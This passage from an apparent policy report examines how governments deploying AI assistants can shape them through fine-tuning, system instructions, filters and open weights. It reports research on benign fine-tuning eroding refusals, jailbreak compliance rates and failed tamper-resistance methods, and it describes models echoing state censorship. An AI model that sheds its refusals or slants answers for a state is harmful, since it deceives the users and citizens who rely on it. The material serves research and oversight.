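The supplier first trains the model on a vast amount of text, which will include accounts of strikes in many countries. It then trains the model how to behave, for example to refuse dangerous requests and treat disputed questions evenly. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec. Repeating this training for one country would cost too much, as Albergotti explains in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026).

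Fine-tuning is cheaper because it starts from the finished model. The ministry might supply a few thousand sample answers in the local dialect. If every sample about unpaid wages recommends the ministry's complaints line and none mentions strikes, the model will tend to answer the worker the same way. The supplier can refuse, because it has to either do the fine-tuning or provide a tool for it.

Standing instructions are text that the model receives before the worker's question, and he normally doesn't see them. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority:

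- Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies. Nobody can override them in a conversation.
- System rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by type of user.
- Developer instructions come from whoever builds a service on OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software uses the model.
- User instructions come from the person asking.
- Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override.

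The labour ministry counts as a developer. It could instruct the model to "discuss wage disputes only in terms of official procedures", and the model should obey unless a root or system rule forbids it. OpenAI gives developers wide freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose business to competitors. That reasoning works for a shop's chatbot but not for the ministry's, because residents with wage complaints have no competing ministry to turn to.

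Filters are separate programs that check a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the worker. Both the supplier and the ministry can run them. If the ministry's app removes every sentence containing the word "strike", it does so after the answer has left the supplier's servers, so training the model cannot prevent it.

Where the servers are and who controls them determine who can read the log of questions, whose courts can demand it and who can switch the service off. The two are separate, since a supplier can run servers in the recipient's capital from an office abroad or let the local owner administer them.

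| Layer | Who can change it | Would the worker notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The supplier | Only by comparing several assistants |
| Fine-tuning | The supplier, or the ministry with the supplier's tools | Only by comparing it with the ordinary version |
| Standing instructions | The supplier and the ministry, at different levels | Rarely |
| Filters | The supplier or the ministry | Yes, if the filter shows a notice |
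| Servers | Their owner and their operator | No |

The model can't do much to enforce rules on the ministry either. According to the Model Spec, it cannot detect whether a separate person is behind a developer's messages. The developer can also insert earlier "replies" that the model never wrote. A rule that protects residents from the ministry therefore has to work even when the model can't detect that there is a resident.

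### Do American AI exports have to carry American values?

The US government wants other countries to buy such assistants as part of a complete American system. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14320 told the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages from groups of companies. Each package must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health or government administration.

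Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes delays and some confusion before the programme opened for applications on 1 April 2026. Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia and used a new name for the programme, the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Only 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

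American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, lists the benefits for sellers as help from US officials in dealing with foreign governments, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal finance, though none of these guarantees a sale.

William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary in charge, hoped that the world's next AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

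The call for proposals, which the Federal Register (2026) published, is much more specific about ownership than about values. Its main conditions are these:

- American content should make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware.
- The owner of an AI model should be at least 51% American-owned and controlled, with exceptions for some open-weight models and foreign "national champions".
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a category in US defence law.
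- The applicant has to describe its privacy and security measures and the cybersecurity standards they meet.
- The package has to serve the US national interest and comply with export controls.

The call has no human rights condition. It also doesn't require models to behave in particular ways, such as refusing to help identify dissidents or telling users about omissions. The closest provision is the privacy requirement, which requires only a description of measures to secure the software and AI systems.

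The review could still take human rights into account, because it considers who will use a package and for what, and the State Department takes part. The US can also use export controls to respond to abuse, as it did with Sandvine. But reviewers choose these packages before they have a buyer, and applicants need not name one, so reviewers can't check a particular government's record at that stage.

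A second phase, which opened on 30 November, is better suited to such a check because it covers specific foreign deals. The department could use that phase to require notice of omitted content or a ban on political fine-tuning.

Some packages also put another company between the recipient and the maker of the model. The software company Salesforce sells a package that runs on both its own models and other suppliers' models, so a ministry that buys it may never deal directly with the company that trained the model. The maker's rules apply to the ministry's use only if Salesforce's contract includes them or the model was trained to follow them.

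### Estonia and Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for selling to governments that want to build on what OpenAI (2025) calls "democratic AI rails". The company's examples of democratic AI include leaving people free to choose how they use AI and preventing governments from using it "to amass control".

OpenAI offered to help build data centres in partner countries, provide a customized ChatGPT for their citizens and raise money for local start-ups. Partners would also invest in its wider Stargate data centre project. OpenAI said it would coordinate the programme with the US government and aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

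Estonia and Abu Dhabi show how different the projects can be. In February 2026 OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students as part of ChatGPT Edu, its education product. This version was adapted to the local curriculum and teaching methods. A wrong answer about Estonian history would be easy to catch there, since teachers and journalists can openly criticise it.

Abu Dhabi is the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of monarchies. On 2 November 2026, four agreements there extended OpenAI's technology to government, the state oil company ADNOC, the investment company Mubadala and education. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carries text from the UAE's state news agency, so it is reliable evidence of what the government wanted to announce, but not of how well the technology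 works.

Abu Dhabi aims to have the world's first "AI-native government". Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) points out that this is a goal and that a single pilot exists today. In outline, the pilot works like this:

1. The government translates a set of its rules on food imports into a form that software can read.
2. OpenAI's model compares an application with those rules and links its assessment to the rule it used.
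3. An official makes the final decision.

An importer who loses a permit could in principle find out which rule was responsible, which is more than many people learn from a human official. But the pilot also shows that a government can change an assistant's output without changing the model. If the government tightens an import rule, the assessments change too. If the method were extended from food to permits for public meetings, the assistant could faithfully apply a restrictive rule and link to the correct paragraph.

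The model runs on GPUs, a type of chip, in UAE data centres. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* distinguishes "data residency", where OpenAI stores a customer's content in the region, from "inference residency", where the chips that produce the answers are there too. Some other processing, such as authentication and analytics, can still take place outside the region.

Running the model on chips in the UAE gives the government more legal and physical power over the machines, but it doesn't by itself let officials alter the model. If OpenAI keeps control of authentication, it can probably still cut off a customer served from chips in Abu Dhabi. The announcement specifies where the chips are but not who administers them.

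### Which promises would cover a government's version?

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, sets out two groups of rules for localization, which means adapting an assistant to a country's language, law, culture or policy.

The first group is "red lines" that apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI will not let anyone use its models for severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out large-scale manipulation and exclusion, as well as uses that erode participation in civic life. It commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

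The second group applies only where OpenAI provides a product such as ChatGPT directly to consumers. Under it, people should have easy access to trustworthy safety information. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI will state in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It will also mark anything it adds.

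On the same day, Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the UAE government, a project that would test these rules. This version would be fluent in the local Arabic and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

OpenAI officials confirmed to Albergotti that the version was for the government's use. The claim about its political line comes from one unnamed person, who described what the customer hoped for, and the details were still under discussion. The public ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE and would show notices where Emirati law prohibits content.

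If the government's version is not a consumer product, OpenAI's promises divide as follows:

| Promise | Public ChatGPT in the UAE | A version for the UAE government |
|---|---|---|
| No use for persecution or mass surveillance | Yes | Yes |
| No use for large-scale manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of users' privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Easy access to safety information | Yes | Not promised |
| Local version keeps the balance of facts | Yes, except where the law requires a change | Not promised |
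| Notice of omitted or added content | Yes | Not promised |

The legal exception in the table comes from the Model Spec, which exempts localization "as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI doesn't repeat the exemption in its February rules where it promises to keep the balance of facts, although its promise of notices assumes that laws will sometimes require omissions. The exemption matters in countries where criticizing the rulers can be a crime, because the law there can require an omission that the government would otherwise have to request.

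The Model Spec also states that OpenAI encourages but doesn't require developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer promises. ChatGPT Edu, the product in the Estonian pilot, is probably one of these subscriptions, since schools rather than individual consumers adopt it. If so, Estonian students may depend on their education ministry for a balanced assistant, much as Estonians depend on their regulators to make X-Road's logs useful.

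OpenAI also promises in *Our approach to the Model Spec* never to use system messages, a type of standing instruction, to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover a version fine-tuned for a ministry, both because that version is not OpenAI's own consumer product and because the slant would come from training rather than system messages.

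### Would a pro-government assistant cross a red line?

If the consumer promises didn't apply, only the red lines would restrict the political content of a government's version. Whether the red lines forbid an assistant that supports the monarchy's political positions depends mostly on what "manipulation" means and who uses the assistant.

An assistant that drafts a government's statements in line with its policy arguably adds little harm, since every government already has press officers who do this. Civil servants also know whom they work for. If a foreign ministry has an official name for a disputed territory, it would be odd for its own assistant to use another.

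The case is different when the same version answers the public or teaches students. A student who asks why a certain lawyer is in prison might receive only the government's account, in a fluent and neutral tone, from a product that looks like ChatGPT. Thousands of such answers could amount to the "scaled" manipulation that OpenAI rules out. This is plausible because one of the November agreements provides for five years of joint work on AI in government, business and education. The announcement does not specify which version of the model students would use.

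OpenAI decides for itself whether a use crosses its red lines. Like a spyware vendor, it must know about a breach, be able to stop it and have a reason to act. It can stop a breach because it runs the model. It is less certain to know about one, because it has also promised to protect users' privacy and governments will want their questions kept confidential. Microsoft faced the same problem with the Israeli military unit's data.

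OpenAI may have the weakest reason of the three to act. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. In February 2026, Albergotti reported that OpenAI was trying to raise another $50 billion and that money from the UAE might again be crucial. In a dispute with this customer, OpenAI could lose an investor and a data centre partner as well as a contract. But OpenAI also sells to people worldwide, who would read about a censored ChatGPT, and Albergotti considers bad press the immediate risk for companies that censor.

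### A filter can show a notice more easily than a fine-tuned model

OpenAI's promise to tell users when something has been left out works best when a filter does the blocking. If a filter blocks a passage about gay rights, the program has a record of the block and can display a message saying that something is missing. The user can then look for it elsewhere.

Fine-tuning creates no such moment, because it makes some sentences more likely and others less likely throughout the answer. If the labour ministry's assistant never mentions strikes, there is no deleted sentence to report, because the model never wrote one. The supplier could train the model to add a warning on certain topics, but it would have to choose the topics in advance and test whether the warning appears. A shift in emphasis is even harder to label, because an answer can include every relevant fact and still give the government's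 version four paragraphs and its critics half a sentence.

Outsiders can test the public version. A researcher can put the same 200 questions to ChatGPT in Abu Dhabi, Tallinn and Chicago, repeat each question several times because the answers vary, and have readers compare the answers without knowing which city each came from. Outsiders can't do this with a version that runs only inside a ministry, which also comes with the fewest promises.

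Albergotti expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media, because models are unpredictable, users can trick them into ignoring restrictions, and uncensored alternatives are available. He is probably right about people who look for another answer, but someone who uses the official assistant because it came with a job or a school account may have no reason to look.

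### What has OpenAI delivered, and did the rules survive October 2026?

No public report seems to confirm that the UAE government has received its own fine-tuned ChatGPT, and the November announcement doesn't mention one. The plan may have been carried out without publicity, become part of the five-year agreement, or come to nothing. The confirmed results in the Emirates are the food import pilot and computing in local data centres.

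The political version is therefore evidence of demand for such a product and of OpenAI's willingness to discuss it, but not that OpenAI has agreed to slant a model's answers.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version groups its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions essentially the same. The consumer promises and their legal exemption were in the same part of the older version as the red lines, so they probably remain too.

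He noticed a shift in how OpenAI explains its root rules. The new version puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking applicable laws. In most countries that would protect users. But where the law forbids criticism of the government, a rule against breaking it could favour the recipient state over the user. How OpenAI would handle such a conflict depends on its more detailed policies.

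*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules in the Model Spec are still defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. So even in the public ChatGPT, a limit promised in the Model Spec passes the first check, that the limit arrives, only as far as training has succeeded. OpenAI can also revise the document, and so remove the limit, whenever it likes.

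### How Anthropic divides the same powers

Anthropic, OpenAI's American rival, published a constitution for its assistant Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. The two companies also differ on what a business customer can hide from users, a more practical difference that matters more to a government.

Under the January constitution, such a customer could restrict the topics Claude discusses, but Claude should still by default tell users what it can't help with, though not necessarily why, so that they can look elsewhere. The construction worker would therefore learn that the assistant doesn't discuss strikes. OpenAI promises a more detailed notice, which includes the type of omission and the reason, but only in its own consumer products.

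Anthropic's rule has nearly the same gap, however, because its constitution covered mainline, general-access models but not models trained for specialized uses. The rule would still limit a government that only wrote standing instructions for an ordinary Claude, but it might not limit one that obtained a specialized model. Both companies are firmest about the products they sell to everyone and leave themselves more freedom where a single large customer is likely to ask for changes.

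### Washington can hold back a model

A recipient government also has to consider the supplier's own government. In June 2026 OpenAI gave way to White House worries about GPT-5.6 and agreed to let the US government preview its latest models, as Combs reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (2026).

A ministry in another country that plans a service around the next model depends on such talks but doesn't take part in them. If Washington's concerns delay a release, the ministry can usually keep using the older model. A withdrawal would be worse, because a hosted service stops when the supplier closes the account. The ministry may still have its data, its sample answers and even the chips in its own capital, but it can't use them to answer questions without the model.

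Export controls give the United States a second means of pressure. Every transaction under its AI exports programme must comply with them, and inclusion on the programme's menu doesn't guarantee a licence. Officials can use this power to protect human rights, as they did with Sandvine, but also to gain leverage in a tariff dispute or favour an ally. A recipient can't easily tell in advance how they will use it, so it has reason to reduce its dependence even if it never intends to abuse the system.

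Suppliers and officials now offer "sovereign AI" as an answer to that worry, though they don't all offer the same thing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke of sharing "a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world", but the programme he was describing is partly meant to keep other countries on American technology. OpenAI says governments ask to build sovereign AI with it, and it offers local versions of a model that it still trains and runs.

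Local data centres protect a government against some foreign demands for its data, but the supplier still controls the model's behaviour and updates. In exceptional cases, the American programme also allows a foreign company to provide the AI model itself in a package for that company's home country, if the US government decides that this serves the US national interest. The recipient could then have a locally trained assistant with locally written rules inside an American-backed package. The call for proposals sets no standard for how that model treats its users.

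If a government does not want its supplier or the US government to be able to change or stop its assistant, it can instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers.

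## Do an AI model's safety limits last once a state holds the weights?

A government that downloads an open-weight model receives its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Any refusals the supplier trained into the model come with them. But the government can retrain the model without anyone's permission and without outsiders finding out.

A model's refusals often weaken unintentionally, because fine-tuning it for a new task or language can erode them. Developers who care about these limits can restore or strengthen them, but suppliers do not yet have a reliable way to stop a determined owner from removing them.

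### How training produces a refusal

A model that has only learned from a vast amount of text will continue almost any request, including one for help with a bank robbery. Preference training is a common way to teach it to refuse. Trainers prepare two answers to each request and mark the one they prefer. For the robbery request, they prefer the refusal. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and repeats this over thousands of examples.

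This training changes the probabilities of the model's answers. To use made-up numbers, an answer to the would-be robber might begin with "Sure" 90% of the time before it and 1% after. The weights still contain what the model learned about robberies. If a camera maker leaves face search out of its software, a city that wants the feature has to write or buy other software. But an owner who wants an AI model to stop refusing only has to shift the probabilities back. Training on unrelated material can also shift them back by accident.

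A government with the weights can also train a model to be stricter than the version it downloaded. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes preference training on a model whose refusals researchers had deliberately removed. In languages with little training data, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 59% to between 3% and 6%, depending on which languages the training examples were in. The share for the supplier's original version was 18%.

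### What the supplier gives up

A supplier that hands over the weights can no longer see how customers use the model, correct it for them or close an account. If the labour ministry runs the model on its own servers, the residents' questions stay there, and the ministry gets the supplier's fixes only if it installs the new version. The supplier can still sue over a breach of the licence if it learns of one, but it cannot recall a file that others have copied.

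Some safeguards run on the supplier's servers and are not included with a model's weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai temporarily withheld the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, citing safety. Baptista and Chen report that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained rejections are in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model has to supply their own screening and monitoring.

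### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model, even on harmless examples, could weaken its refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on ordinary material, including general instructions, programming tasks, maths problems and medical questions. They then gave each of the 138 resulting versions 288 harmful requests and counted how often each version complied.

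Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138. The table shows five of the models after the lighter of the study's two kinds of fine-tuning.

| Model | Complied before | Versions with weakened refusals | Complied after, in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
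| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |

Fine-tuning on maths and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, while fine-tuning on general instructions usually weakened them. But repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random starting point changed compliance by up to 26 points, so a ministry has to test the version it will actually use. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters. The leading open-weight models are much larger and may behave differently.

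Cao and colleagues also investigated why the refusals weakened. They built a probe, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests using the numbers inside the original model, and applied it unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. The probe worked as well as before in every version at the end of the user's request. But just before the answer began, harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones. At that point, the probe kept a median of 38% of its original separation in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in versions whose refusals had held.

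Fine-tuning therefore preserved the information that a request is harmful but weakened its connection to refusing. Developers repairing the model may not need to teach it again what counts as harmful. However, the probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

Studies of this type are only indirect evidence of how a state might abuse a model. Their examples of harmful requests include robbing a bank and building a bomb. An official looking for government critics might instead ask the model to sort 5,000 complaints by each writer's likely political views. A model that refuses every request about bombs could still do this, because it looks like office work.

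### Fine-tuning for another language

Governments often adapt a model because it handles the national language badly. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested how this affects a model's refusals of harmful requests. They wrote 1,000 harmless examples with the help of an AI model, translated them into eight languages, and fine-tuned six small models on each language separately. They then tested each version on 440 harmful prompts in English, and tested those trained on another language on the same prompts in that language too. Native speakers reviewed the translated prompts.

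| Model | Fine-tuned in | Complied with English prompts, before → after | Complied with prompts in that language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

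Fine-tuning increased compliance with harmful prompts in some cases and reduced it in others. The Qwen model appeared to become safer, but fine-tuning may simply have damaged it, since it also answered fewer ordinary requests. Testing only in English can miss a loss of safety in other languages. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, a larger Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese, although its compliance in English generally fell when the fine-tuning was in another language.

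All six models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the smallest ones changed most, so the table probably overstates the risk for a large national assistant. The direction of the risk is still hard to predict. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, warns that adapting models to African languages may weaken their safety unless developers adjust it again afterwards.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends some inexpensive precautions. Developers should repeat the safety tests in every language the model will serve and have a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which version produced them. They can also mix a few dozen of the original model's refusals into the new training material, then check whether the model has started to refuse harmless requests. Only the recipient can carry out these precautions, though a supplier can recommend them.

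### What did national assistants keep?

Companies and research institutes build most national assistants, often with their government's encouragement. Two examples are Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX, and a Nordic model from AI Sweden, the national AI centre. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of both. Their makers built these versions by taking Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta, and training it further on selected Thai or Nordic material. According to the paper, neither maker documented any safety measures.

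The researchers combined each of ten harmful questions with 75 known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Llama 3 gave a harmful answer in 15.6% of the 750 attempts. The Thai and Nordic models did so about two to three times as often.

Ten questions are a narrow test, and the comparison doesn't show when the limit failed. Meta releases Llama 3 both with and without the training that makes it a chat assistant. The makers may have started from the version without that training, which never had Meta's refusals, or from the chat version, whose refusals then didn't last. The user is equally exposed either way, but the remedies differ, because a maker who starts without the chat training has to write its own safety training.

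In return, the makers got a model that was more fluent in Thai. Native speakers rated Typhoon's fluency at 3.0 out of 5, against 1.0 for Llama 3. Local knowledge did not improve in the same way. Typhoon answered 45.8% of the questions in a Thai exam correctly, compared with 47.1% for Llama 3 and 72.7% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

Other regional projects show that adaptation can make a model safer. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), models from SEA-LION, a Singaporean project for Southeast Asian languages, gave safe answers to questions about local culture more often than the models they build on. *IndoSafety* (2025) reports that Indonesia's SahabatAI gave unsafe answers to 25–45% of test questions. In the same study, fine-tuning another regional model, Sailor2, on safety examples written for Indonesia reduced unsafe answers in every risk area measured, with only a small loss of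 ability on other tasks.

Such work can cover harms the original supplier never considered, such as an insult that only makes sense in Javanese. The people who train the adapted model decide whether to include it. Separate filters are also under local control. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents a safety filter for eight Southeast Asian languages, but whoever runs the server can switch it off, and it doesn't yet cover Khmer or Lao.

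Fine-tuning doesn't erase everything a supplier put in, either. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes a Ugandan chatbot that still echoed Beijing's political line because it was built on Qwen-3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. So even when fine-tuning removes protections the recipient wanted, it can leave a political slant the recipient may not have noticed.

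### Can a supplier make refusals hard to remove?

Researchers have tried to build limits that survive retraining. Their methods work at different stages:

- **Filtering the training data.** The supplier removes dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, before training begins. The model then has less to reveal if its refusals fail.
- **Unlearning.** The supplier suppresses knowledge the model has already acquired and tries to make it hard to learn again.
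- **Resistant training.** The supplier simulates attempts to retrain the model for harm and adjusts the weights so that such attempts work less well.
- **Protected fine-tuning.** The person adapting the model uses a method that leaves the parts involved in refusing mostly alone.

Protected fine-tuning helps preserve a model's refusals only if the ministry wants to keep them, because the ministry chooses the method. It can also make the adapted model less capable. In its developers' own tests, the method in *RefusalGuard* (2026) preserved refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but in one comparison the model solved 63.5% of a set of maths problems, compared with 72.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

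The other methods are meant to withstand an owner who does not cooperate, but independent tests have been discouraging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that the best unlearning methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights, so several hundred steps is a short training run, which a government could easily do.

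The methods are hard to compare because researchers test them differently. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of attacks and measurements. Few suppliers publish such tests themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

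According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI reported that hostile fine-tuning did not bring gpt-oss up to the company's thresholds for high capability. This is reassuring about the most severe misuse, but it shows how dangerous the altered model became, not whether it still refused harmful requests. The report describes the effectiveness of safeguards against real attacks as uncertain.

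Filtering the training data is the most durable approach in principle, because an owner has to supply whatever the model never learned. It works better for withholding rare technical knowledge than for preventing human rights abuses. A supplier can leave out papers on pathogens and still sell a useful assistant. But a ministry needs an assistant that can summarise messages, compare names and guess a writer's opinions for legitimate work, so the supplier can't leave out those abilities, even though the ministry could also use them to build a list of dissidents.

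### Were the limits there at delivery?

A model's refusals can't last if its supplier trained them badly or not at all. Much of the public evidence on Chinese open-weight models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports and so has an interest in poor results for Chinese models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the comparison as "American vs. adversary AI".

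CAISI's later work includes *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and, with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Evaluation published | What it found about refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
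| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks to develop a working attack. Answered more sensitive biology questions than US models, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Did not refuse to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations in a test network |

The centre's evaluations do not all cover safeguards. The one of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026) reports only on capability and cost.

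Part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models may come from filters rather than training. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the Anthropic and OpenAI models with their suppliers' extra filters switched on. The comparison is therefore a poor basis for judging which company trains its models better, but it realistically shows what a government would get if it ran GLM-5.2 itself without adding filters. CAISI tested only what users could obtain through prompts. It warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round the model's safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks.

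Tests by the French non-profit SaferAI support the broad finding. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. For example, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests and that GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than earlier Chinese models.

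The centre's independence has since come into more doubt. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had asked officials at the centre, now renamed CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices. It also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, but NIST lists a post on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. A government choosing a model would do better to repeat the tests than to rely on either the supplier or the supplier's rival.

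### Why a state might still want the weights

Holding the weights protects a state from suddenly losing its assistant. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. Meanwhile, a foreign ministry that had built a service on either model had to wait, while one using downloaded weights would have been unaffected.

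Local control has everyday benefits too. Residents' questions do not have to pass through a foreign company's servers, and a developer can add a language the supplier considers too small to justify the expense. Wang notes that open-weight models let local developers adapt and run a system without depending on a foreign company's interface. A government can also have good reasons to reject a supplier's judgement, such as when a model refuses to discuss contraception with a health worker.

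The chairmen of two US House committees describe China's release of open weights as a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence, and compare it with the spread of Huawei equipment (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The comparison is only partly right, because Moonshot AI can't switch off a copy of Kimi K3 that runs in another country's data centre. But a government that has built its services around one family of models may find it costly to switch if the next version is closed or expensive. The chairmen also warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, which is a problem for any buyer who relies on a short test.

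Open weights allow much deeper tests than hosted models do. Cao and colleagues needed the weights to place a probe inside each model, which outsiders usually can't do with ChatGPT or Claude. But as with MOSIP's code, researchers can examine only the published version. If a ministry keeps its fine-tuned copy secret, they can test the original model but not the one that answers residents. A regulator with the power to demand that copy could run the same harmful requests through both versions, in every official language, and publish how many refusals the ministry's changes had removed.

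## Can one state's speech restrictions reach AI users in other countries?

Some refusals in an exported model protect a government rather than the model's users. A developer in Kampala who builds on a Chinese model may want to keep its refusal to explain bomb-making but not its refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

A state's speech restrictions do reach AI users abroad. The evidence is strongest for Chinese models, because censorship remains in at least some copies that people download and run elsewhere. Several American models also refuse to criticize governments that punish their critics more often than they refuse to criticize other governments, though nobody has established why. State media in the training data can also tilt a model's answers, even if its developer didn't intend it.

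### China's rule for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, described in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions.

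By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed this registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. The rule targets services, but a company that trains a model to comply with it may offer the same model abroad.

### What do Chinese models refuse to discuss?

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused less than 3% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

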